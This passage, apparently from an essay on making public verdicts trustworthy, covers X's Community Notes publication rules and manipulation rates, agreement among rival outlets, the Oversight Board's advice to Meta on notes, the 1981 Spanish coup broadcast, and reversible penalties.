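Community Notes faces the same trade-off. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note as soon as its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X has already published. When Laprevotte replayed ten months of X's data, this rule published 35,945 additional notes, and notes that both systems published typically appeared about an hour sooner. Good notes were also harder to suppress: one hostile account could block 5.6% of the notes it targeted, compared with 24.4% under X's system. But five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their chosen notes published, compared with 4.0% under X's system.

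One approach is to require agreement from people or organizations with different interests. Suppose each of five rival outlets would report a true verdict 90% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, independently of the others. If people act only when at least four outlets report a verdict, they act on 92% of true verdicts and fewer than 1% of false ones. Requiring all five would almost eliminate false verdicts but would also block 41% of true ones and give any single outlet a veto. The benefit disappears if the outlets share an owner or copy their reports from the same chatbot.

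Agreement between two opposing groups may not protect a third. In *Board Provides Country-Level Factors to Guide Community Notes Rollout*, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, advises the company on its own similar system of notes. The board warns that such systems tend to reduce a society's divisions to a single line. In the equation above, each rater has only one fᵤ. If fᵤ captures the split between two large parties, a false note about a religious minority could win support from both and score well. The board recommends that Meta withhold notes from countries in crisis or with a history of large disinformation networks. Meta says in its published response, *Community Notes PAO*, that it is implementing the board's first recommendation in part.

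Another reply is that powerful people will seek control of shared channels even if courts and evaluators avoid them, and avoiding them leaves them to whoever wants to spread a false verdict. On the evening of 23 February 1981, armed Civil Guards held Spain's parliament hostage, and soldiers occupied the state television studios for a time. Shortly after 1 am, after the soldiers had left, King Juan Carlos appeared in uniform on the same network and condemned the coup. The coup had collapsed by midday.

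A public channel can also carry a correction, but the correction helps only if people can still reverse what they did in response to the verdict. If an evaluator withdraws its finding, suppliers can restore a service they suspended, but they can't undo a bankruptcy. An agreement made beforehand could therefore call for a temporary suspension first and allow a permanent penalty only after an appeal.
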